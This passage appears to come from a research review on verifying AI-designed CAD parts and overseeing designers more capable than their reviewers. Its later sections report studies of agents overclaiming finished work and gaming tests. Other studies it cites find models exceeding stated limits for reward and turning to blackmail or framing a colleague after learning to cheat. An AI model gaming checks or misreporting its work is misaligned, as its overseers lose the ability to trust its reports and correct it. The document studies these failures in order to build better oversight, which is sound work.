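A model can get a respectable score even when it ignores the evidence. A blind baseline measures how well a model can score without the evidence, with everything else kept the same. On *BenchCAD*'s questions about renders, Zhang and colleagues got the baseline of 0.375 mentioned earlier by blanking the images. With real images, the best model scored 0.587, but OpenAI's o3 scored 0.327, which is lower than it would have scored by guessing typical answers without the images.

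The baseline for questions about code, with the code removed, was lower, at 0.223, so the raw scores for images and code are hard to compare. The formula *Back2Struct* uses to subtract a blank image's score corrects for this. It lowers the best image score from 0.587 to 0.34, but the best code score only from 0.838 to 0.79. The corrected gap between reading images and reading code is therefore nearly twice as wide as the raw gap.

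Zhang and colleagues ran the same kind of test on the task of writing a program from four renders. GPT-4o's parts had a mean IoU of 0.188 with real images and 0.080 with black ones. A low IoU therefore needs careful reading, since the CAD specialist Cadrille-RL scored 0.068, less than GPT-4o did with black images. The share of GPT-4o's programs that ran was 87.0% in both conditions, so whether a program runs evidently doesn't show whether the model used the images.

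The same method works on a visual judge. The tester gives the judge the request for the plate with blank renders or renders of another part, which it should never approve. If it approves 30% of the time, it is relying on the request, or on the program if it can see that too, and its approvals of real plates deserve less weight.

### Faults in BenchCAD's prompt and grader

Benchmarks are verifiers too, and outside users sometimes find faults that the builders missed. In June 2026, Anthropic reported three problems with *BenchCAD* in the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

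The first was the typo mentioned earlier, which swapped all four camera positions in the prompt. The prompt also tells models to match the orientation exactly and not to remap the axes, so a model that used the stated positions could lose points by following the instructions. Nobody seems to have published scores for the same model with both versions of the prompt. A rough comparison suggests the typo had little effect on Claude models' scores. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.274 in the original paper, and its successor Opus 4.8 scored 0.273 in Anthropic's tests with the corrected prompt.

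The second problem was a false reject in the grader. A CadQuery program usually ends with a Workplane, an object that holds the geometry and some information about how the program built it. A program can also return the bare geometry, which Anthropic calls a raw shape. For the example plate, `plate` is the Workplane and `plate.val()` is the raw shape. Both describe the same solid, but the grader stopped with an error on the raw shape. Anthropic noticed this with models like GPT-5.5. This fault is worse than a random error of the same size because it penalizes models with one particular coding habit, which distorts the ranking.

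Anthropic also left out 26 of the 17,900 records because their reference programs didn't produce a STEP file. All 26 records had passed the benchmark's filter and an expert's inspection of the renders. A difference between software versions could have caused the failures.

An earlier version of the card listed the grading fix among the changes Anthropic had made before running its tests. Anthropic corrected this in a changelog entry of 25 June 2026, writing that the published scores did not include the fix and that it expected the effect to be negligible. (The entry gives the section number as 8.15.4, but the *BenchCAD* results are in 8.16.4.)

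Later results partly support this. The benchmark's maintainers had accepted both fixes by 24 July, when Anthropic published the card for Claude Opus 5, and the new scores included them. On samples of 1,000 parts, Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.379 without tools under the old grader and 0.378 under the new one. With tools, its score rose from 0.650 to 0.678, though other details of the set-up may also have changed. These figures don't show the effect on GPT-5.5, the model for which the fix matters most.

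These faults call for different tests. Running all the reference programs through the grader again would have exposed the 26 bad records, but not the problem with raw shapes if the reference programs all end with Workplanes. Finding that problem requires testing the grader on good parts written by someone with different coding habits, as in the first step of the procedure above. No test of the grader could reveal the typo, because it was in the instructions, but a person who tried a few tasks with only the prompt and the pictures might have noticed it.

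### Audits of other benchmarks

Few audits of CAD benchmarks have been published, and most concern how a benchmark counts failures. *CADFather* (2026), an agent that rebuilds CAD programs, points out that published scores on CADENA-Bench, the test set from Kabisov and colleagues, cover only the valid parts each system produced, so each system is scored on a different set of parts. CAD-Recode, an older system, has a mean IoU of 0.686 on this benchmark, but 28% of its outputs were invalid. Counting those as zero would lower its score to about 0.49.

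*GOPR-CAD* avoids the problem by giving both pass rates. CADFusion, one of the systems it tested, passed 64% of the structural checks on its valid parts, but only 31% when the parts it failed to deliver counted as failures.

Rodrigues and colleagues may have done the most thorough audit of a grader when they added checks to their own and regraded 519 attempts, which they could do because they had kept the models' outputs. According to the BenchCAD project's GitHub page, its maintainers grade all leaderboard entries themselves from raw predictions, so they can also apply a repaired grader to old results. Regrading can't correct for the camera typo, because the models wrote those programs after reading the wrong instructions and would have to do the tasks again.

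## Using the checks to oversee a designer more capable than its reviewer

Anyone who reads a little Python can review the program for the example plate, but few people could review a mechanical clock that a model spent three hours designing. The gap between what models can design and what people can review will grow as models improve. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions. Amodei and colleagues described it in 2016 as making good use of limited human supervision when training AI, and Bowman and colleagues described it in 2022 as supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task needs.

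Most proposed methods for overseeing a more capable designer use AI to help a person judge its work. In debate, models argue for and against a claim, and a person judges the arguments. In recursive reward modelling, AI models evaluate other models' work, in a hierarchy that ultimately rests on human judgement. Process reward models score each step of the work as well as the result. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), it is too early to rank these methods for AI agents in real use, and *Comprehension Audits* found no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production. CAD allows a more direct check on some questions, because a reviewer can measure a part without following the designer's reasoning.

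### Whether checking is easier than designing

Scalable oversight relies on the idea that checking work is often easier than producing it. This is clearly true when the checker already has the answer. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), for example, gives its grading models a reference answer or solution, so they don't have to be as capable as the models they grade. Reviewers of a new part usually have no such reference.

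Checking the plate takes about as much work as designing it, since the program and the measuring script are both short. But checking takes less skill, because someone who can't program can still measure a printed plate with a caliper, push bolts through the holes and hang a weight from it.

A mechanical alarm clock, one of the tasks in FunCADBench, is a harder test of the idea:

| How the reviewer finds out | Plate | Alarm clock |
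|---|---|---|
| Measuring | Size of the plate; number, width and position of the holes | Overall size; whether parts overlap in a given position |
| Trying a printed copy | Whether the bolts fit and the plate holds 50 N | Whether the alarm rings at the set time |
| Trusting a simulation | Peak stress at the rims of the holes | Whether the clock jams in a rare combination of positions |
| Asking the customer | Which way the load pulls; whether a child might hang on it | How loud the alarm should be; whether nightly winding is acceptable |

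A person who couldn't design a clock can still tell whether the alarm rings at seven. But complexity makes simulation the hardest check for the reviewer to judge. An engineer can compare a plate's simulated stress with a textbook formula, but no simple formula predicts whether a whole clock will jam, so the reviewer has to trust the simulation's friction values and contact settings.

In FunCADBench, a weaker designer also tests a stronger one. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra prepare the final tests for every model's mechanisms, including those of Claude Fable 5.1, which completed ten more mechanisms than Astra did. Astra only had to adapt the benchmark's fixed test templates. For requests outside the benchmark, the designer proposes the test template itself and a second agent reviews it, which is a weaker safeguard. Zhang and colleagues also printed several mechanisms, including a two-digit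 counter and a gravity timer, and filmed them working. They present these as examples, so it is unknown what share of the mechanisms that pass in simulation would work when printed in plastic.

Writing down what to test may be the hardest part of the reviewer's job. In *Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models*, Zou, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked Astra to design 12 objects from text. All 12 met every listed requirement, and 11 were valid solids. But some had gaps or lacked mechanical connections, and none of the listed requirements covered these faults. Zou and colleagues conclude that professionals still need to verify the results.

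Understanding a finished part isn't always easier than making one. When Zou and colleagues asked Astra to identify the holes, slots and other machined features of six existing models, it got three completely right. It took between 24 minutes and two hours per model, compared with between 23 minutes and a little over three hours to design an object from text.

Splitting a hard question into smaller ones helps, but *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that some of the smaller questions may still need judgement, and experts may disagree about them. For example, to find out whether the plate is strong enough, reviewers can ask about its stress, its material and its load. Instruments can settle the first two, but someone has to judge how much weight people will put on the shelf.

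### Four properties of a useful check

To be useful for oversight, a check should be quick and inexpensive enough to use often, be independent of the designer, cover the faults that matter, and still work when a model is trying to score well on it. The table gives rough judgements of how well the main checks meet these criteria for a part like the plate.

| Check | Cost | Independence from the designer | Coverage | Resistance to optimization |
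|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel measurements | Seconds | High if someone else writes the list | Listed properties only | High for listed properties, none for others |
| Reference shape | Seconds | High | Whole shape, but small features barely count | Medium |
| Visual judge | Seconds to minutes | Low if the judge is a similar model | Broad but unreliable | Low |
| Simulation | Minutes to hours | High if the designer can't change the set-up | Behaviour under the chosen conditions | Medium |
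| Test of a printed part | Hours | High | The tested conditions, including effects nobody modelled | High under those conditions |
| Expert review | Minutes to hours of scarce time | High | Broad, including the customer's intent | Medium, because people can miss hidden faults |

A check can easily lose its independence from the work it tests without anyone noticing. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 cases in which an agent wrote finite element software, checked it and submitted a faulty version. In 71 of them (28.5%), the agent's check shared an error or an untested assumption with the software.

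Barkley and colleagues used a stronger model as the judge to avoid the bias of a model judging its own work. This isn't possible when the designer is the strongest model available. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), which describes a system of cooperating agents, makes the judge's task smaller instead. The judge receives one claim, the evidence for it and the relevant requirement. It doesn't see the designer's full history, because that could lead it to adopt the designer's assumptions, and it doesn't redo the whole task, because that could introduce new errors.

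The checking code also needs to be independent. *Wrong Design Intent Is Worse Than Never Conditioning* (2026) describes a model that completes CAD programs from a short description of the intended features. Originally, the same software wrote the descriptions and scored the completed programs, in both cases by searching program text for patterns. Because a program can contain the right pattern without building the right shape, the researchers replaced the scoring part with code that inspects only the finished solid. *CAD-from-Code* (2026), a system for generating CAD tasks, keeps the reference parts and checking files away from the designer, which also makes it harder to copy an answer.

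### Testing a design report claim by claim

A reviewer can require the designer to list its claims about the part, then have a separate system test each one. A report on a faulty version of the plate might produce these results:

| Designer's claim | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The plate has four 5 mm through holes | Read the holes from the kernel | True |
| The peak stress under 50 N is 13 MPa | Run a separate simulation | False, about 30 MPa at the holes |
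| The holes stay 8 mm from the edges when the length changes | Rebuild the plate at 100 mm | False, 18 mm from the short edges |
| I measured the final version | Read the log of the designer's tool use | False, the program changed after the last measurement |
| The plate is safe for home use | None | Too vague to test |

The false stress figure could be an honest mistake, because the simple formula ignores the holes. The claim about measuring the final version is different because it concerns the designer's own work. Reviewers can also use the log to check whether the designer already had evidence against a claim about the part, as DeepSeek V3.2 did when it declared its half-bored bushing done. The software that runs the tools has to keep the log so that the designer can't edit it.

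*PhysDesignBench* (2026), a benchmark for physics design agents, distinguishes three faults in how agents check and report their work. An agent may claim to have finished despite knowing that an essential requirement is unmet, skip a relevant check, or overstate what its checks established. A language model labels these faults, and nobody has yet compared its labels with human judgements.

Evidence from other kinds of work suggests that such reports need testing. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of those incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) describes 35 reports in which agents certified their own work. In three, the agent noticed a discrepancy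 but blamed something outside its work, such as a defect in its own test software. All three submissions later failed a test on the point the agent had dismissed.

Rodrigues and colleagues tested a separate checker for CAD. One copy of a model planned the part, another wrote the program, and a third compared the CAD kernel's measurements with the request. The table compares this setup with a single attempt and with the earlier rule that a designer must see measurements of its final program before declaring it done. Each row covers 156 attempts.

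| Set-up | Declared done | Correct when declared done | Valid but wrong parts declared done | Correct parts overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 98% | 64% | 22 | 64% |
| Designer must see the measurements | 81% | 96% | 5 | 78% |
| Separate checker | 57% | 96% | 4 | 62% |

The checker made the reports about as trustworthy as the rule did, but the system produced fewer correct parts, and the checker did not approve 11 of the correct ones. Most of the other failures were programs that never produced a valid solid. Rodrigues and colleagues attribute these to the programmer receiving the checker's comments instead of the raw measurements. Giving the designer the measurements and having a separate system test its final claims might avoid this, but they didn't try that combination.

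The models also reported their confidence, which averaged 0.97 on single attempts, although only 64% of the parts declared done were correct. With measurements, confidence became better at separating good parts from bad ones for three of the four models. Qwen 3.7 Max kept answering 1.0 whether its part was right or wrong. A reviewer should therefore treat a confidence figure as a claim to check against the model's record.

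A designer that chooses which claims to make about its part can leave out the weak points. If its reward depends on the share of claims that pass, it also has a reason to make fewer and vaguer claims. The reviewer should therefore base its questions on the original request and ask for numbers where possible. Requiring the designer to list what it didn't check also helps.

When a claim about a part fails a check, the repair can break something that worked before. CIT-CAD, a system described in the survey *Advances in Agentic Computer Graphics* (2026), writes the design intent as a set of constraints. It accepts a repair only if every constraint that held before still holds and violations decrease.

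### Where to spend expert time and physical tests

Scripts can run the quick checks on every part, but an expert has time to inspect only some parts. One way to choose them is to pick those for which the checks give conflicting results. Suppose a model designs 200 parts a week and the expert can inspect 20. The automatic checks give conflicting results for 15 parts, and 40% of those are faulty. The other 185 pass every check, but 3% of them are also faulty.

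If the expert chooses 20 parts at random, they will find about one of the 12 or so faulty parts. If they inspect the 15 disputed parts and 5 random others, they will find about six, assuming they recognise every fault they see.

In any one week, the expert finds almost nothing in the random inspections, but only they measure how many bad parts pass all the checks. After 20 weeks, the expert will have inspected 100 parts that passed all the checks and found about three faulty ones. The true share of faulty parts among those that pass could still be anywhere from about 0.6% to 8.5%, so the estimate is rough, but without it nobody would know whether the checks all miss the same faults.

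The cost of a failure matters as well. A disputed drawer knob with a 40% chance of a fault that would cost $5 has an expected loss of $2. A ceiling bracket that passed every check might have only a 3% chance of a fault, but if it could cause $10,000 of damage, its expected loss is $300. The expert should inspect the bracket first. A simple ranking is

```
priority = chance of a fault × cost of failure × chance the inspection finds it
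           ÷ cost of the inspection
```

That chance depends on the kind of inspection. Ordinary renders, for example, don't show a sealed cavity. How the checks disagree often suggests what to do next. If a simulation gives half the stress that a textbook formula does, someone should check the loads and supports or test a printed copy. If all the measurements pass but a visual judge flags one side, a person can look at that side in a few seconds.

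A model's stated confidence can also help decide which cases to send to people, if it is reliable. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people and an AI assistant checked whether sentences were factually correct. The assistant was more accurate than people when its confidence was high, but less accurate when its confidence was low. Choosing between their answers based on its confidence was therefore more accurate than relying on either alone. But the assistant's confidence was fairly well calibrated. If a designer always states a confidence of 1.0, as Qwen 3.7 Max does, this method would send none of its designs to the expert.

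Adding a person doesn't guarantee a better decision. *READY or Not* (2026), which treats human supervision as a limited budget, cites studies in which teams of people and AI did not reliably outperform the better of the two working alone. A reviewer who approves whatever the model recommends adds cost without checking the model's work.

### Experiments with human and AI reviewers

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked people to judge a stronger model's CAD parts, giving measuring tools to one group but not the other. Existing studies cover only parts of this problem. Rodrigues and colleagues plan a related follow-up on whether engineers notice a faulty part when the model reports success.

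The closest study with non-experts is *InstructMesh* (2026), which concerns AI-generated meshes, not CAD programs. Twelve students with no experience of 3D modelling inspected five objects with faults such as sealed openings and thin walls. They found 90.4% of the faults and had the most trouble with errors in how the mesh was connected. They would probably find a smaller share in ordinary use, because in the study every object had at least one fault and the students were told to look for faults.

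The participants then repaired the objects with an AI tool and judged the results. An independent expert found that 16 of the 156 repairs had failed, and the participants had accepted 11 of those 16. The two sets of judgements were closely aligned overall, as the paper says, because most repairs succeeded, but oversight depends on noticing the ones that failed.

An expert can miss faults too. In a blind review of 81 parts with renders, a practising engineer who co-authored the study by Rodrigues and colleagues agreed with the measuring program on 83% of the parts. Most of the disagreements came from the ambiguous L-shaped bracket. Of the 18 silent failures on other parts, the engineer passed three. Either the program was too strict about those three, or the engineer missed three of the 18 faults.

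A third study, *Selecting and verifying load-bearing periodic cells for elastic-wave band gaps* (2026), compares an AI model with and without checking tools on the design of repeating structures that carry a load and block certain vibrations. OpenAI's Codex agent worked on 78 design briefs with basic search and evaluation tools, and on the same number with extra tools for proving what is possible. On the 54 specifications with a settled answer, its average correctness rose from 43% to 92% with the extra tools, mainly because it wrongly rejected fewer feasible requests. The true gain is less certain, because the extra tools included the same checker that established which requests were feasible. The agent was also solving the briefs itself, not judging another model's work.

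A model can also notice a fault without finding its cause. In an example from *CADReview* (2025), GPT-4o saw that a part had the wrong number of slots, but was misled by a variable's name and introduced more errors into the program. A smaller model trained for the task found the faulty loop.

### Whether cheating learned on flawed checks spreads

Training a designer on objective checks could make it reliable or teach it to cheat in ways that carry over to other work. The evidence below comes from coding and other tasks, because none of the experiments trained a model on CAD.

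*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason for optimism. The team trained small Qwen models on medical, legal and financial questions, using different AI graders to supply the reward. Models trained with a cheap grader, Gemma 4 26B, scored on average only 0.01 below those trained with the best grader available, on a scale with a maximum of 1. Gemma cost about 99% less than the models that did the final grading. However, very weak graders harmed training. So did Qwen3 8B, which was grading itself when the 8B model was trained, even though its verdicts agreed fairly well with the reference. The study measured the quality of the answers and did not test whether the models became dishonest.

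Even an accurate reward can teach a model to break rules that the reward leaves out. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on tasks with stated limits, such as how many times it could call an outside service. Extra calls produced more real work and therefore more reward. Only a quarter of the training tasks rewarded breaking a limit, yet after 128 training updates the model gained reward by doing so in 97.9% of attempts on one task. An AI model that designs parts in CAD could likewise learn to exceed a limit on simulation runs, even if its reward measured strength accurately.

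Shen then subtracted a fixed penalty whenever the log showed a violation. On 32 unfamiliar tasks with changing rules, the model trained with the penalty finished 89.1% of the work without breaking a rule, compared with 53.1% for the model trained without it. Both models completed all the work, so the penalty didn't reduce productivity on these tasks. Good behaviour learned from a check can evidently spread to unfamiliar tasks too.

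Several experiments show cheating spreading between tasks. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models learned to cheat on arithmetic puzzles by exploiting the tests, then cheated on ordinary programming problems. They learned to cheat even when just 1% of the example solutions did so, and reinforcement learning amplified the cheating. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) found that training a model to game coding tests raised its rate of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training on sycophancy raised the rate of gaming coding tests from 4.2% to 28.3%.

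How reward hacking generalizes also depends on the model family. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, GPT-OSS models trained on some exploits used unfamiliar ones more often whether or not anyone asked them to cheat, while Qwen models did so only when asked.

More worryingly, a model that learns to cheat may also become harmful in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests. The prompt described ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests ran. Models that learned to cheat did so almost every time, and they also behaved worse in unrelated scenarios, including one where the model could blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system and another where it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. Models trained after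 the researchers had closed the loopholes showed no such change.

Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting also prevented the wider misbehaviour. Jose and Stastny then tried to teach the same idea beforehand, using about 56,000 synthetic documents. The resulting model spoke favourably of reward hacking, as intended, but after it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents. Asking a model about its values is therefore a poor substitute for testing its behaviour after training.

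Results from other models are mixed. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3-mini became more deceptive about its tool use when it trained with tests it could cheat, and less deceptive in a comparison run. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained four open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. The models readily learned to cheat but did not consistently misbehave in other ways. One version of Olmo 32B framed a colleague in 27% of trials, while GPT-OSS 120B hardly changed when it learned to cheat from prompts.

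The two sides of the dispute can be reconciled because they concern different kinds of grading error. Plesner and colleagues show that training can tolerate a grader that is sometimes wrong. In the experiments on cheating, models could find an error in the grader and exploit it repeatedly for a reliable reward. For a CAD checker, closing a loophole that is always rewarded is therefore probably more important than slightly improving average accuracy. A developer should also test the trained designer's honesty on tasks outside CAD, because a better score on parts wouldn't reveal whether training had made it less honest.

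Cheating can carry over from one problem to the next even without training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that started without such an example. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rate fell to 39%. Starting a new session for each part is therefore a simple precaution, although it can't remove a tendency to cheat that the model learned in training.
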